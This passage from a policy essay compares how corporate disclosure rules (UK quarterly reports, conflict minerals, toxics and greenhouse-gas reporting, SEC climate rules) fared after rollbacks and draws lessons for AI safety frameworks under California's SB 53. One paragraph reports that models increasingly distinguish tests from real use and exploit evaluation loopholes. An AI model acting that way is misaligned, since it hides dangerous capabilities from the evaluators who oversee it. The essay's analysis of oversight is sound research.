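| Investment Association | September 2017 | FTSE 100 | 43 | 43% |
| Investment Association | September 2017 | FTSE 250 | 167 | 67% |

The later dates probably explain only part of the difference. In one passage, a fuller draft titled *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) dates the same 45 departures to October 2016, the month of the Investment Association's first count. The choice of companies doesn't explain the difference either, because a sample of 471 must include some companies too small for the FTSE 350, and small companies were more likely to stop.

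The two counts may have used different definitions. Pozen and colleagues treated regular trading statements (brief updates on sales and similar figures) as quarterly reporting when they classified companies' practices before 2007. If the Investment Association counted only formal statements, it would have recorded a company that switched to trading updates as having stopped, while Pozen and colleagues would have recorded it as continuing. Neither source confirms this. The Investment Association was also campaigning against quarterly reports, so it had a reason to favor a high count of companies that had stopped.

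The figures all show that most companies were still reporting one year after the repeal. By the third year, 210 of the 350 largest companies had stopped, according to the Investment Association. A study that measured the effect of the repeal at the end of 2015 would have missed most of this decline.

The Investment Association's campaign against quarterly reporting probably contributed to its later decline. The association said its members found the reports formulaic and a distraction from long-term strategy. It asked companies to stop issuing them, asked any that continued to explain why in public, and began telling its members which companies still reported quarterly. Over the next eleven months, the number of FTSE 350 companies issuing quarterly reports fell 23 per cent, from 181 to 140. Firms can keep disclosing after repeal because readers expect it, but that reason disappears if readers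 ask for less.

### Which British companies stopped, and why the others didn't

The companies that stopped quarterly reporting early were mostly small, although IR Impact's *National Grid drops quarterly reporting to stress long term* (2015) records one very large exception. Size mattered less than a company's general openness. Nallareddy and colleagues examined which companies had voluntarily given investors forecasts of their sales or earnings. With other characteristics held constant, those companies had about 60 per cent lower odds of stopping, and most of the difference between large and small companies disappeared.

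Of the 45 companies that stopped, only nine had published quarterly reports before the law required them. The other 36 had started because of the law. The law's lasting effect depends on what share of such companies stopped, but Pozen and colleagues don't report how many were in their 2014 sample. In their earlier sample, 515 of 739 companies had started because of the law. If the same proportion held in 2014, about 328 of the 471 had, and roughly 11 per cent of them had stopped by the end of 2015, compared with 6 per cent of the companies that had reported voluntarily. On this rough estimate, nearly nine in ten of the companies that started because of the law were still reporting a year after it ended.

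Practitioners gave the researchers three reasons why so few companies had stopped reporting. Companies already had the internal processes, so another report cost little. Investors had got used to the reports and might take their absence as a sign of trouble. British law still required companies to announce news that could move the share price, and some managers preferred presenting results on a regular schedule to making sudden announcements. These reasons fit the persistence model described earlier, since the yearly benefit of reporting seems to have exceeded its yearly cost.

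British quarterly statements cost little to keep producing. Some ran to only a few pages, and auditors rarely looked at them. An American quarterly report contains full financial statements that an outside accountant must review, and the SEC estimates that a company would save about $425,000 a year by moving to half-yearly reports, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. One benefit of continuing was attention from financial analysts, since companies that stopped lost more analyst coverage than those that continued.

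Disclosure could also hurt the company making it. Energy companies were more likely than others to stop disclosing, and many of them made heavy losses in 2015 as oil prices fell. Pozen and colleagues suggest that these companies may not have wanted to announce bad news more often. If disclosure were voluntary, an AI developer whose safety results were getting worse would have a similar reason to stop publishing them, just when outsiders most needed to see them.

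British companies probably kept reporting quarterly by choice. Both the EU and the British government had wanted the rule to end, so companies had little reason to expect it back. Some had shares trading in the United States, where investors are used to quarterly figures. But the SEC notes in its 2026 proposal that American law does not require foreign companies to report quarterly, and Nallareddy and colleagues found no significant difference in American trading between the companies that stopped and those that continued. A duty not to mislead investors survived the repeal and covered voluntary reports, which may have helped readers keep trusting them.

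### The reports that survived said little

Companies' reports became less informative even before the repeal. Among companies that already reported quarterly in 2005, 52 per cent included both sales and earnings. By 2010, three years into the mandate, only 19 per cent did. Nearly all the companies that started reporting because of the law published descriptions without both figures. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that companies which had volunteered numbers switched to descriptions when they saw that the regulator would accept less. Companies that continued reporting after the repeal remained just as vague.

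The decline had begun before 2007, and the financial crisis followed soon after, so the mandate may not have caused all of it. There was no comparison group to test this, because every company without quarterly reports had to start producing them. Still, a disclosure law could plausibly do lasting harm by leading companies to cut voluntary disclosure to the required minimum. A developer that had voluntarily published a detailed safety plan might cut it back to what SB 53 requires, then keep publishing the shorter version after a repeal. Someone who checked only whether each developer still had a framework would count this as a success and miss the lost detail.

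The British case provides almost no evidence about whether changes in conduct last, because conduct doesn't seem to have changed in the first place. Pozen and colleagues compared capital spending, research spending, and holdings of property and equipment. Companies that had to start quarterly reporting did not invest less than those already doing it, and companies that stopped did not invest more. The second comparison covers only 2014 and 2015 and includes just 45 companies that stopped, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Large investment plans also take more than a year to change.

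### Conflict minerals after the 2017 statement

The conflict-minerals rule is closer to a safety rule, because it was meant to prevent harm to people other than the companies' customers. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo raise money from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told the SEC to make companies that use these minerals disclose where the minerals come from. The SEC finished the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first disclosures in 2014.

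A company first checks whether its products need any of the four minerals and, if they do, must make a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin. If the inquiry suggests that the minerals may have come from the Congo or its neighbours, the company must investigate its suppliers more thoroughly, which the rule calls due diligence, and publish a report. A company that discovers its purchases helped an armed group has to disclose the fact, but the law doesn't punish it for the discovery, as *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* points out.

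In April 2017, after a court had struck down part of the SEC's conflict minerals rule on free-speech grounds, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the required due diligence and the report on it. The rule was not repealed. The case is relevant to the AI laws because a future attorney general could weaken SB 53 in the same way, without a vote in the legislature.

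Companies mostly carried on doing due diligence after the SEC's staff said they would not enforce that requirement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews a sample of the filings every year. In 2018, the first full year after the staff statement, 1,117 companies filed, and 94 per cent of those required to do due diligence reported that they had done it, according to FineScale's *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*.

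The number of companies filing has fallen 24 per cent since the rule began, from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. SEC officials suggested mergers and changes in how companies do business as reasons, while some people in industry told GAO that companies didn't expect enforcement if they failed to file, as Mondaq reports. SEC staff replied that such companies could still face enforcement.

The timing gives the officials some support. Filings fell by about 4 per cent a year between 2014 and 2018, and by less than 3 per cent a year over the next four years. If the 2017 statement had persuaded many companies to stop, the decline should have sped up. In 2023 the number rose for the first time since 2014. But some companies may have filed in the early years before learning that the rule didn't cover them, which would make the early decline look steeper than it was. Researchers could settle much of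 this by checking how many of the 1,321 original filers still make products that contain the minerals, excluding those that had merged or left the stock market.

GAO's other figures are weaker evidence of compliance than they seem. In 2022 about 99 per cent of filers said they had made the country-of-origin inquiry, but this excludes every company that had stopped filing. Only about half of the filers could reach even a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that companies' tracing programmes had hardly changed for several years. The programmes had survived without the threat of enforcement but were improving little.

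It is hard to say whether firms continued voluntarily. The statute was still in force, and a later SEC could have withdrawn the staff statement much more easily than Congress could pass a new law. In 2017 the EU adopted its own conflict-minerals regulation, which imposed duties on importers from 2021. A manufacturer that sold parts to larger companies would have had to answer their questions about its suppliers anyway. Continuing each year therefore helped firms avoid a possible later penalty and keep customers who had legal duties of their own.

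Companies had been sending questionnaires to suppliers and following them up since 2014, and this work made up most of the yearly cost. For the companies that continued to comply, the benefit was evidently larger than the yearly cost. The result doesn't show that they would have paid much more to avoid a dangerous mine, since the rule let them comply by reporting that they couldn't trace their gold.

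### Did the minerals rule change anything in the Congo?

*Conflict Minerals* (2024), GAO's final report on the rule, concludes that the disclosures have not reduced violence and that armed groups are still fighting over gold mines in the east of the country. Gold is part of the problem because it is easier to smuggle and harder to trace than the other three minerals. GAO analyzed the violence statistically, reviewed a sample of 100 filings, and interviewed officials, experts and companies, according to Cooley (2024), another law firm.

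But violence in the Congo depends on much more than what American companies buy. A company could have stopped buying from mines under armed control in 2014 and kept to that decision after 2017 without affecting the fighting, because the armed groups sold their gold to other buyers. Experts and people in industry did tell GAO that the rule had encouraged companies to trace their minerals better. This is evidence that companies changed their conduct somewhat under the rule, but it comes from interviews and doesn't separate the years before the staff statement from those after it.

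The evidence so far doesn't show what companies actually bought. Many of them name the smelters and refiners in their supply chains, and independent auditors check some of those plants. A researcher could compare the share of audited smelters on each company's list before and after April 2017. Private manufacturers that never had to file would make a good comparison group, if customs records or a cooperative supplier could show where they bought their metal. A fall among the filing companies relative to the private ones would mean that companies kept filing reports after they had become less careful about their sourcing.

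### A short holiday from the Toxics Release Inventory

The EPA's change to the Toxics Release Inventory affected factories that handled fairly small amounts of toxic chemicals. Factories normally file a detailed form for each listed chemical, with the quantities they released, treated or recycled. Below a certain amount of waste, they can use a short form that names the chemical without giving quantities. On 22 December 2006 the EPA raised that limit for most chemicals from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000, with a lower cap on how much of the waste a factory could release. It also allowed the short form for the first time for some chemicals that build up in the body and the environment.

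The Small Business Administration's advocacy office supported the change and estimated in *Questions for Thomas Sullivan, US Small Business Administration* that small businesses would get about half of the relief. GAO warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that many communities could end up with less information about local pollution.

Congress reversed the change in a spending act signed on 11 March 2009, which declared that the rule had no force. The EPA (2009) restored the old requirements on 27 April, and they applied to all reports due on 1 July that year, according to ISHN (2009), a trade magazine for safety managers. The relief therefore covered only the reports due in 2007 and 2008.

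We found no study of what happened to emissions at these factories, though one may exist. GAO wrote its report after only one round of filings, too early to measure any response. It is also unclear how many eligible factories kept filing the detailed form after it became optional. Few had much reason to, because the form meant extra work every year and a factory that released a few hundred pounds of a solvent would gain little from telling its neighbours the exact figure.

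Apart from changing what they reported, factories could have become more or less careful with their waste. A factory that had replaced a toxic solvent with something cheaper would have kept the replacement, because switching back would cost money. A factory that paid each year for extra treatment to improve its published figures would have had less reason to continue. The reporting relief also gave some factories a new incentive to be careful, since one with 5,500 pounds of waste could qualify for the short form by eliminating 500 pounds. The EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) lists promoting recycling and treatment among its aims.

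The quick reversal makes a good study possible. During 2008, managers had every reason to think the short form would be enough, but the reports due in July 2009 required full quantities for that year. A researcher could group factories by their waste in 2005, before any of them could have changed it to qualify for the short form, and then compare the change from 2005 to 2008 at those just under 5,000 pounds and those just over. Only the first group could have expected to withhold its figures. The recession cut production in 2008, but it should have affected both groups similarly.

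Even in that study, if emissions had stayed low, it would be hard to tell whether firms had made a lasting change or were waiting to see whether the rule would return. Managers who followed politics might have expected a new president or Congress to restore it, and two years is a short time to dismantle a treatment system.

### The EU's cut to sustainability reporting

The EU recently made a much larger cut to its disclosure rules. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would eventually have made about 50,000 companies report on their environmental and social effects. The first group, mainly large listed companies, published their reports in 2025. That year the EU postponed the duty for companies that had not yet started, and in December negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This limit became law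 in early 2026.

Counting the companies that publish reports after being released from the directive could easily mislead, because most of them had never reported under it. If one of these publishes now, it is starting voluntarily, though it may already have spent money on preparing. Any lasting effect would appear among the companies that reported in 2025 and then fell outside the new limits. They have had time for only one or two more annual reports, which may be too few to show whether they will continue, since British companies were still stopping their reports in the third year after their rule ended.

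The cost test suggests that fewer of these companies will keep the full report than kept quarterly statements in Britain. The directive required hundreds of facts and an outside check on them, which is expensive every year. A shorter report that satisfies a bank or a large customer would cost much less. Many companies may therefore keep publishing a report under the same title but without the outside check. Losing that check would matter more to a careful reader than the report's length.

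Some firms will also keep disclosing because other companies have to report. A supplier with 600 employees may be exempt from the directive, but a carmaker that buys its parts may still have to report on its supply chain and ask the supplier for its figures. If the EU later also exempted the carmaker, the supplier might stop disclosing.

Europe has unusually good data for measuring conduct. The carbon-market register that Downar and colleagues used could show whether companies released from reporting let their emissions rise. A study could compare companies with slightly fewer than 1,000 employees to those with slightly more, provided both groups had reported in 2025 and met the turnover limit. It would need several years of figures, since an early effect can fade, as it did in Britain.

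### What this implies for the cost of keeping a safeguard

Companies kept reporting when it was cheap to do so. The American report, which is more demanding than the British one, costs an estimated $425,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for an AI developer just over SB 53's $500 million threshold. Publishing a safety framework online and updating it once a year probably costs no more. If the British pattern holds, most developers would keep publishing their frameworks for a year or more after a repeal, even if few readers wanted them.

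Holding back a model for a month cost about $83 million in the earlier example, nearly 200 times the yearly saving from fewer financial reports. These four cases don't show whether companies would keep bearing a cost of that size after the rule behind it was gone, and nobody has yet measured this.

Researchers who want to measure whether AI developers become less careful after a disclosure rule is weakened or repealed will have to start while the rule is in force. When a factory switched to the short form, it stopped reporting the figures that could have shown whether it was polluting more. Repealing SB 53 would likewise end the internal-use summaries, the best official evidence of such a change. Outside evaluators could keep a partial record of their own, such as how many days each developer gave them to test a model before release, but they would need to begin before anyone knew the law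 was going to change.

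## What makes a disclosure rule survive a change of government?

Opponents of a disclosure rule often find it easier to cut it back or delay it than to abolish it. Five American rules that faced hostile governments or courts after 2010 show several ways of doing this. Four things seem to affect how well a rule survives: its legal form, how organised the users of its data are, what it costs companies, and whether other jurisdictions require the same disclosures.

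### Who defends a rule after it passes

A disclosure rule burdens a few companies and benefits many people. The companies therefore have good reason to lobby against it, while most of the people it helps never think about it. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* (2007) by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson's account of this problem and examines why some rules overcome it. Legislators usually pass disclosure rules in a crisis, and support fades as news coverage declines.

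The book covers 15 American disclosure systems. Fung, Graham and Weil call a system sustainable if, over time, it covers more of the problem, becomes more accurate and gains more users. This is a higher standard than staying in force. Company accounts and mortgage-lending records improved in all three ways, while reports on union finances and workplace hazards improved little.

They attribute the difference to support from organised users and from companies that gain from disclosing. A system with neither tends to erode. Mortgage disclosure had both. Community groups used the records to expose discrimination and bargain with banks, and some urban banks that were good at serving high-risk borrowers occasionally spoke up for the rule. Campaign-finance disclosure has plenty of organised users but little support from the politicians who must disclose, so it expands after scandals and weakens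 between them.

The law requiring unions to disclose their finances had neither. Congress passed it in 1959, and until 2000 a member who wanted a report had to visit a government office or order more than a hundred pages by mail, which might cost $15. Few members asked for anything better. Yet in 2003 the Bush administration, with support from non-union businesses, demanded far more detail. The theory would not have predicted that a government that disliked unions would strengthen a neglected rule. Fung, Graham and Weil also placed the 15 systems on their chart after seeing how each had turned out, so the good fit between support and survival is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

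Companies generally come to support a rule only after they have adapted to it. Some food manufacturers supported national nutrition labels because the labels opened a market for healthier products and spared manufacturers from needing a different label in each state. An AI developer facing several state laws also has reason to want a single national rule, but a weak rule would meet that need as well as a strong one.

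In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik studies larger reforms, such as tax reform and airline deregulation, and argues that the lasting ones destroy the old arrangement of interests. His clearest example of success is airline deregulation, as Kelman explains in *How to sustain reforms* (2008). Deregulation eliminated the agency that had championed the old system and bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation. New airlines invested in routes that made sense only under the new rules. Patashnik also describes "smothering", in which a reform stays on the books while later policies defeat its purpose.

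Disclosure laws seldom cause that much upheaval. SB 53, for example, does not close any agency or bankrupt any opponent. The nearest equivalent to the new airlines would be auditors, insurers and model-testing firms whose business depends on the disclosures, and these may take years to grow. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommend asking before a policy passes whether it will build this kind of support or undermine itself. An expensive rule whose disclosures few people read would probably undermine itself, because it would annoy companies without winning supporters.

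Reformers also can't bind their successors, which Patashnik and Zelizer call a commitment problem in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). They cite statistical research by Maltzman and Shipan, which found that laws passed while one party controlled the government were more likely to keep their original form. California and New York both passed their AI laws under one-party control. But a law may not last even under a friendly successor. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 began to unravel under George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed.

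### Rules that came back with less detail

American employers have long had to record injuries at work, but most of these records used to stay at the workplace. In 2016 OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, told most workplaces with at least 250 employees to send it a yearly summary, a log of every injury and a report on each incident. After the presidency changed hands in 2017, OSHA never accepted the logs or the incident reports. In January 2019 it formally dropped the requirement to submit them, citing the risk to workers' privacy, but it still required the summary. In July 2023, under another president, OSHA restored much of the detailed reporting for workplaces with at least 100 employees in the most hazardous industries.

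The summary probably lasted because sending it to OSHA took employers almost no effort. They already had to compile it and post it at work. Organised users then made it more valuable by getting it published. When the Labor Department refused to release the summaries, the campaign group Public Citizen and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a newsroom, sued. In 2020 two federal courts rejected the department's claim that the figures were confidential, and OSHA began to put them online, even though the administration had just cut the rule back.

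The disclosure rule for oil and mining companies had a rougher history. In section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to make these companies report what they pay to governments, so that citizens of resource-rich countries could track the money. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the first rule, and a federal court struck it down in 2013. The charity Oxfam sued the SEC for taking too long to replace it, and the SEC issued a new rule in 2016.

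Congress and President Trump cancelled the second rule in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature, cancel a recent agency rule, and it forbids the agency to issue another in substantially the same form. But Congress left section 1504 in place, so the SEC still had to write a rule, and it had to be substantially different. The version it adopted in December 2020 lets companies report combined payments for much larger units, such as all their oil wells in one province, whereas the 2016 rule generally required figures for each contract.

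Companies filed the first reports under the third rule in 2024, fourteen years after the statute passed, and they probably would not have filed any without it. By then, Canada, Norway, the EU and Britain had passed similar laws, and companies such as Shell and BP had been publishing their payments for years. The American statute helped inspire some of those laws, so it may have had more influence abroad than at home in its first decade.

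### Disclosure that outlived the limits on conduct

In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, adopted rules to stop internet providers from blocking websites or discriminating against some traffic. It also made providers publish how they managed their networks, how well their service performed and what it cost. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down the limits on blocking and discrimination but upheld the disclosure rule. Providers had to keep publishing this information while the FCC brought back limits on conduct in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and after another appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

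The commission that repealed the conduct rules in 2017 kept disclosure, though it dropped some of the details added in 2015, such as figures on lost data. It argued that bans were unnecessary because customers could leave a provider whose published practices they disliked, and the Federal Trade Commission could punish one that broke its word. This argument supports the earlier worry that disclosure can take the place of stronger regulation. It also explains why a disclosure rule can survive a government that dislikes regulation, since disclosure is the mildest alternative to doing nothing.

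The greenhouse-gas reporting programme that Tomar studied has also, so far, outlasted limits on emissions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it all greenhouse-gas standards for road vehicles (National Law Review, *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks*, 2026). On 14 September it repealed most of its 2024 limits for power stations, according to an EPA (2026) fact sheet. The EPA had proposed in September 2025 to end most of the reporting programme, but had not made that proposal final by late 2026.

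The EPA has instead kept postponing the reports. The 2025 figures were due in March 2026, but the agency moved the deadline to 30 October and then to 10 March 2027, three weeks before the 2026 figures are due. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), the agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and could not get its electronic reporting system ready. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project sued over the latest delay on 22 October. More than 8,000 facilities are still legally subject to the programme, but none has yet had to report its 2025 emissions, which is close to what Patashnik calls smothering.

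Companies have helped to defend the programme. Some told the EPA that the data help them comply with foreign laws and show that American goods have a low carbon intensity, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). But *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the oil and gas industry sought weaker methane reporting while trying to save the federal system as a whole. The EPA's proposal would suspend reporting until 2034 even for the oil and gas operations that stay in the programme, so the industry may end up with less reporting than it wanted.

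Even if the programme survives, it may stop affecting behaviour. If managers cut emissions for fear of stricter limits, as Tomar's results suggest, they now have much less reason to do so. The reports could still continue for years as a useful record of emissions.

### A rule that no company ever had to follow

In March 2024 the SEC voted 3–2 to require nearly all public companies to disclose climate risks that could materially affect their business, and many of the larger ones to disclose their emissions. Opponents sued immediately, and on 4 April the SEC suspended the rule until the case was decided. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court. These dates come from the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

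The SEC then told the court that it did not intend to reconsider the rule either. That would have left the judges to decide the case without the agency defending the rule. Instead, the court paused the case in September 2025 and held that the SEC was responsible for deciding whether to repeal, change or defend the rule, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*.

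On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. It received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and told the court on 31 August that it was still reviewing them, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates have questioned whether the reversal is lawful, so rescission could lead to another lawsuit. More than two years after the vote, the rule has not been rescinded, but no company has had to file a disclosure under it.

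The main difference from section 1504 is that no statute required the SEC to write a climate rule. The commission relied on its general powers to protect investors, and it now says that the rule went far beyond them. The early suspension also hurt the rule's chances of survival. Some companies had begun to prepare, but none had settled into a reporting routine, and investors had not yet received any reports to rely on.

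California is going ahead with part of the same idea. Its SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, with the first reports due on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, a federal appeals court let that requirement stand but found that companies likely can't constitutionally be required to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish a report on climate-related financial risk under a companion law. National Law Review's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) predicts that a lower court will block both of those requirements. According to Simpson Thacher (2026), the appeals court treated the emissions that a company reports for itself as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily, and applied a much tougher test to the other disclosures. An AI developer's safety framework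 is more like a risk report than a count of emissions, so a rule requiring one could face the tougher test.

### Comparing the five rules

| Rule | Legal form | Organised users | Cost to companies | Similar duties elsewhere | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace injuries | Agency rule under general powers | Campaigners, reporters | Low for the summary, higher for the detail | Some state agencies | Summary lasted; detail dropped, then partly restored |
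| Oil and mining payments | Specific order in a statute | Oxfam and other anti-corruption groups | Moderate | EU, Britain, Norway, Canada | Two rules lost; a weaker third is in use |
| Internet providers | Agency rule | Consumer groups | Low | Few | Lasted, with some detail removed |
| SEC climate rule | Agency rule under general powers | Large investors | High | California, EU | Suspended before it began |
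| Greenhouse-gas reporting | Agency rule that Congress had asked for | Researchers, states, some companies | Moderate | Several states | In force, but with reports delayed |

Five cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and the ratings for users and cost are judgments. The two SEC rules are still useful to compare because the same agency issued both and industry groups challenged both in court. The SEC brought the payments rule back twice because Congress had specifically ordered it, but nothing compels the agency to replace the climate rule if it rescinds it. Organised users are less decisive. Large investors wanted climate disclosures but could not keep the rule in force. Users achieved more when they could invoke a statute in court, as Oxfam did, or demand an existing set of data.

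An executive order is the weakest protection because a new president can revoke it with a signature. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. To repeal an agency rule, officials normally have to propose the change, read the comments and defend the result in court, which is partly why the EPA and SEC have taken so long. The same steps protect cuts in regulation once they are final, but they only slow a later government down. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) warns that the SEC's current cuts to company disclosure may not outlast the administration. A company that dismantles its reporting team after a rollback could have to rebuild it four years later.

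Companies save less from a repeal when other jurisdictions impose similar duties, but only if those duties have their own legal basis. At least nine states refer to the federal greenhouse-gas rule in their own programmes. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities adopts the federal measurement methods without fixing a version, so a federal repeal could make it unworkable. California specifies a dated version of the federal rule, which protects its programme from later federal changes. New York adopted a separate reporting rule in December 2025, with the first reports due in June 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DEC Finalizes Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Regulations* (2025). The state's environment commissioner said the rule would let her department collect the data "despite proposed rollbacks on the federal level", the Warwick Advertiser's *DEC finalizes pollution tracking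 program* reports.

### How the AI duties score

The same four factors are mixed for frontier AI. In this table, "strong" means a factor makes the duty more likely to last.

| Factor | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Strong: the statute itself sets out the duties | Strong for the main duties; medium for any rules DIGIT adds | Strong for the AI Act; weaker for the voluntary Code |
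| Organised users | Weak, though growing | Medium: a dedicated office and a research centre | Medium: the AI Office, but few outside readers |
| Cost to companies | Strong: publication is cheap | Strong, despite the levy | Medium: fuller model reports and outside evaluation |
| Similar duties elsewhere | Medium: close copies in other states, partial overlap with the EU | Medium, for the same reasons | Medium: the American laws overlap only in part |

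SB 53 has a more secure legal form than any of the five federal rules, so a hostile governor would have more difficulty undoing it. The statute itself lists what a framework must contain, so the duty applies without an agency first writing a rule, and only the legislature can repeal it. Its weak point is enforcement, because an attorney general could decline to seek fines. In New York, any requirements that DIGIT adds by rule would be more vulnerable than the statute, much as OSHA's detailed injury reports were.

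The EU's duties are set out in a regulation, which can be amended only if the member states and the European Parliament agree. That makes them difficult to change in principle, but the EU scaled back its sustainability-reporting directive less than four years after adopting it, when companies complained about the cost. Companies could make the same complaint about the AI Act's heavier duties. The Code of Practice is more vulnerable because it is voluntary.

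SB 53's main weakness is that its disclosures have few organised users. Researchers, journalists and a few advocacy groups read safety frameworks, but no large industry depends on them as investors depend on company accounts. New York may do better because civil servants at DIGIT and academics at Binghamton University's research centre need the disclosures for their work and so have a reason to defend them, although a governor could still leave DIGIT short of staff.

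Developers are divided, which Fung, Graham and Weil would consider a good sign. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while Meta declined to sign the EU's Code. A developer that already publishes detailed plans loses little from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. But its support may extend only to what it already does. The oil and gas industry similarly defended greenhouse-gas reporting while asking for less of it. A company can sincerely support a requirement to publish a framework and still oppose a requirement that would make its test results easy to compare.

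Duplicating a disclosure rule across states protects it better against repeal in one state than against federal action. New York copied California's definitions into its own law instead of referring to them, so a repeal in California would leave the New York text intact. A single act of Congress, however, could displace all of the state laws. The EU duties would survive such an act, but they would not replace the frameworks and risk summaries that the public can now read in the United States.

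Developers post the public documents that California requires on their own websites, so officials can't delay them, as they can the federal greenhouse-gas data, by postponing a filing date or leaving a reporting system unfinished. The confidential reports on incidents and internal use go to a state office instead. If that office stopped reading them or let the filing system lapse, the public might not find out for years.

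## Do published safety frameworks hold developers to anything?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, but the company writes the framework itself and can change it later. Developers have acted on some of their commitments, in some cases before any law required them to. But one of the best-known commitments was dropped within two months of SB 53 taking effect. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its safety claims, but under laws much older than SB 53.

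### How a developer can break its own promise

Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "We will not release a model above our cyber-risk threshold until an outside team has tested it for four weeks." If the developer releases such a model after two weeks of testing, it has violated SB 53, and the Attorney General can sue even if nobody was harmed. If the developer writes in its transparency report that the testing took four weeks, it has also made a false statement.

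Suppose instead that the sentence reads, "We involve outside experts in testing where appropriate." The same two-week test would not violate it. Neither would skipping outside testing entirely, if the developer could argue that none was appropriate. The law applies equally to both companies, but a court could enforce only the first company's commitment.

A precise promise can also fail to bind a developer when it depends on a test result. Many frameworks use an "if-then" form, in which the developer adds a safeguard if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A developer whose tests miss the capability can keep its promise without adding the safeguard.

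The promise is weaker still because the developer can rewrite its framework. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish and justify a change, so a company could cut the four weeks of testing to two on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change to the public a month later. A court might hold the company to the published version in the meantime, since the law requires developers to publish the framework they follow, but the statute doesn't settle this. The transparency report is due at release and might reveal the shorter test earlier.

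### The incentive to promise less

A company that expects to occasionally break a strong promise has a reason to make a weaker one. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and manages four weeks of outside testing for 80 per cent of them. It would break a promise of four weeks about 0.8 times a year, but it would never break a promise of two weeks if its testing always lasted at least that long. The weaker promise would make its framework look less impressive, even though its testing would be the same.

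The fine is too small to explain much of this incentive. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, 0.8 violations a year would cost at most $800,000, even if the state caught all of them. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost about $83 million, so cutting a test by two weeks would save about $40 million. A company that cared only about the fine could therefore leave its impressive promise in place, break it and pay the fine.

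The larger consequences are harder to predict. A lawsuit can expose internal messages, occupy senior staff for years and end in a court order dictating how the company operates. Lawyers who draft a framework also know that few people will thank them for an ambitious promise and that the company may blame them if it breaks one. Developers have already published vague statements under California's training data law for a similar reason.

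Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that outsiders can see when a developer weakens a commitment. A developer that replaces "four weeks" with "where appropriate" must publish the new text, and anyone can compare the two versions. It might lose staff or customers from the embarrassment, so it may keep the stronger wording even though the law would allow the change.

This works only if the old wording was precise. A developer that has always promised to involve experts "where appropriate" can reduce its testing to nothing without changing the text. Visibility therefore helps protect existing high standards but does little to create new ones. It may even discourage them, since a company that makes a bold promise and withdraws it gets worse publicity than one that never made it. A cautious new developer would probably take this into account when writing its first framework.

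### What happened to the frameworks after January 2026

Companies were already adopting safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Counting the frameworks published since then would therefore show little about the law's effect. Comparing the promises in the old and new versions would be more useful.

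Some of the voluntary promises seem to have mattered. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is roughly what an if-then commitment should produce. The companies might have added the safeguards without a framework, because an attack would bring bad publicity. Still, they did not wait for proof of danger, though that would have been easy, and no American law yet required them to follow a framework.

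Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the most prominent retreat. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version puts more emphasis on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

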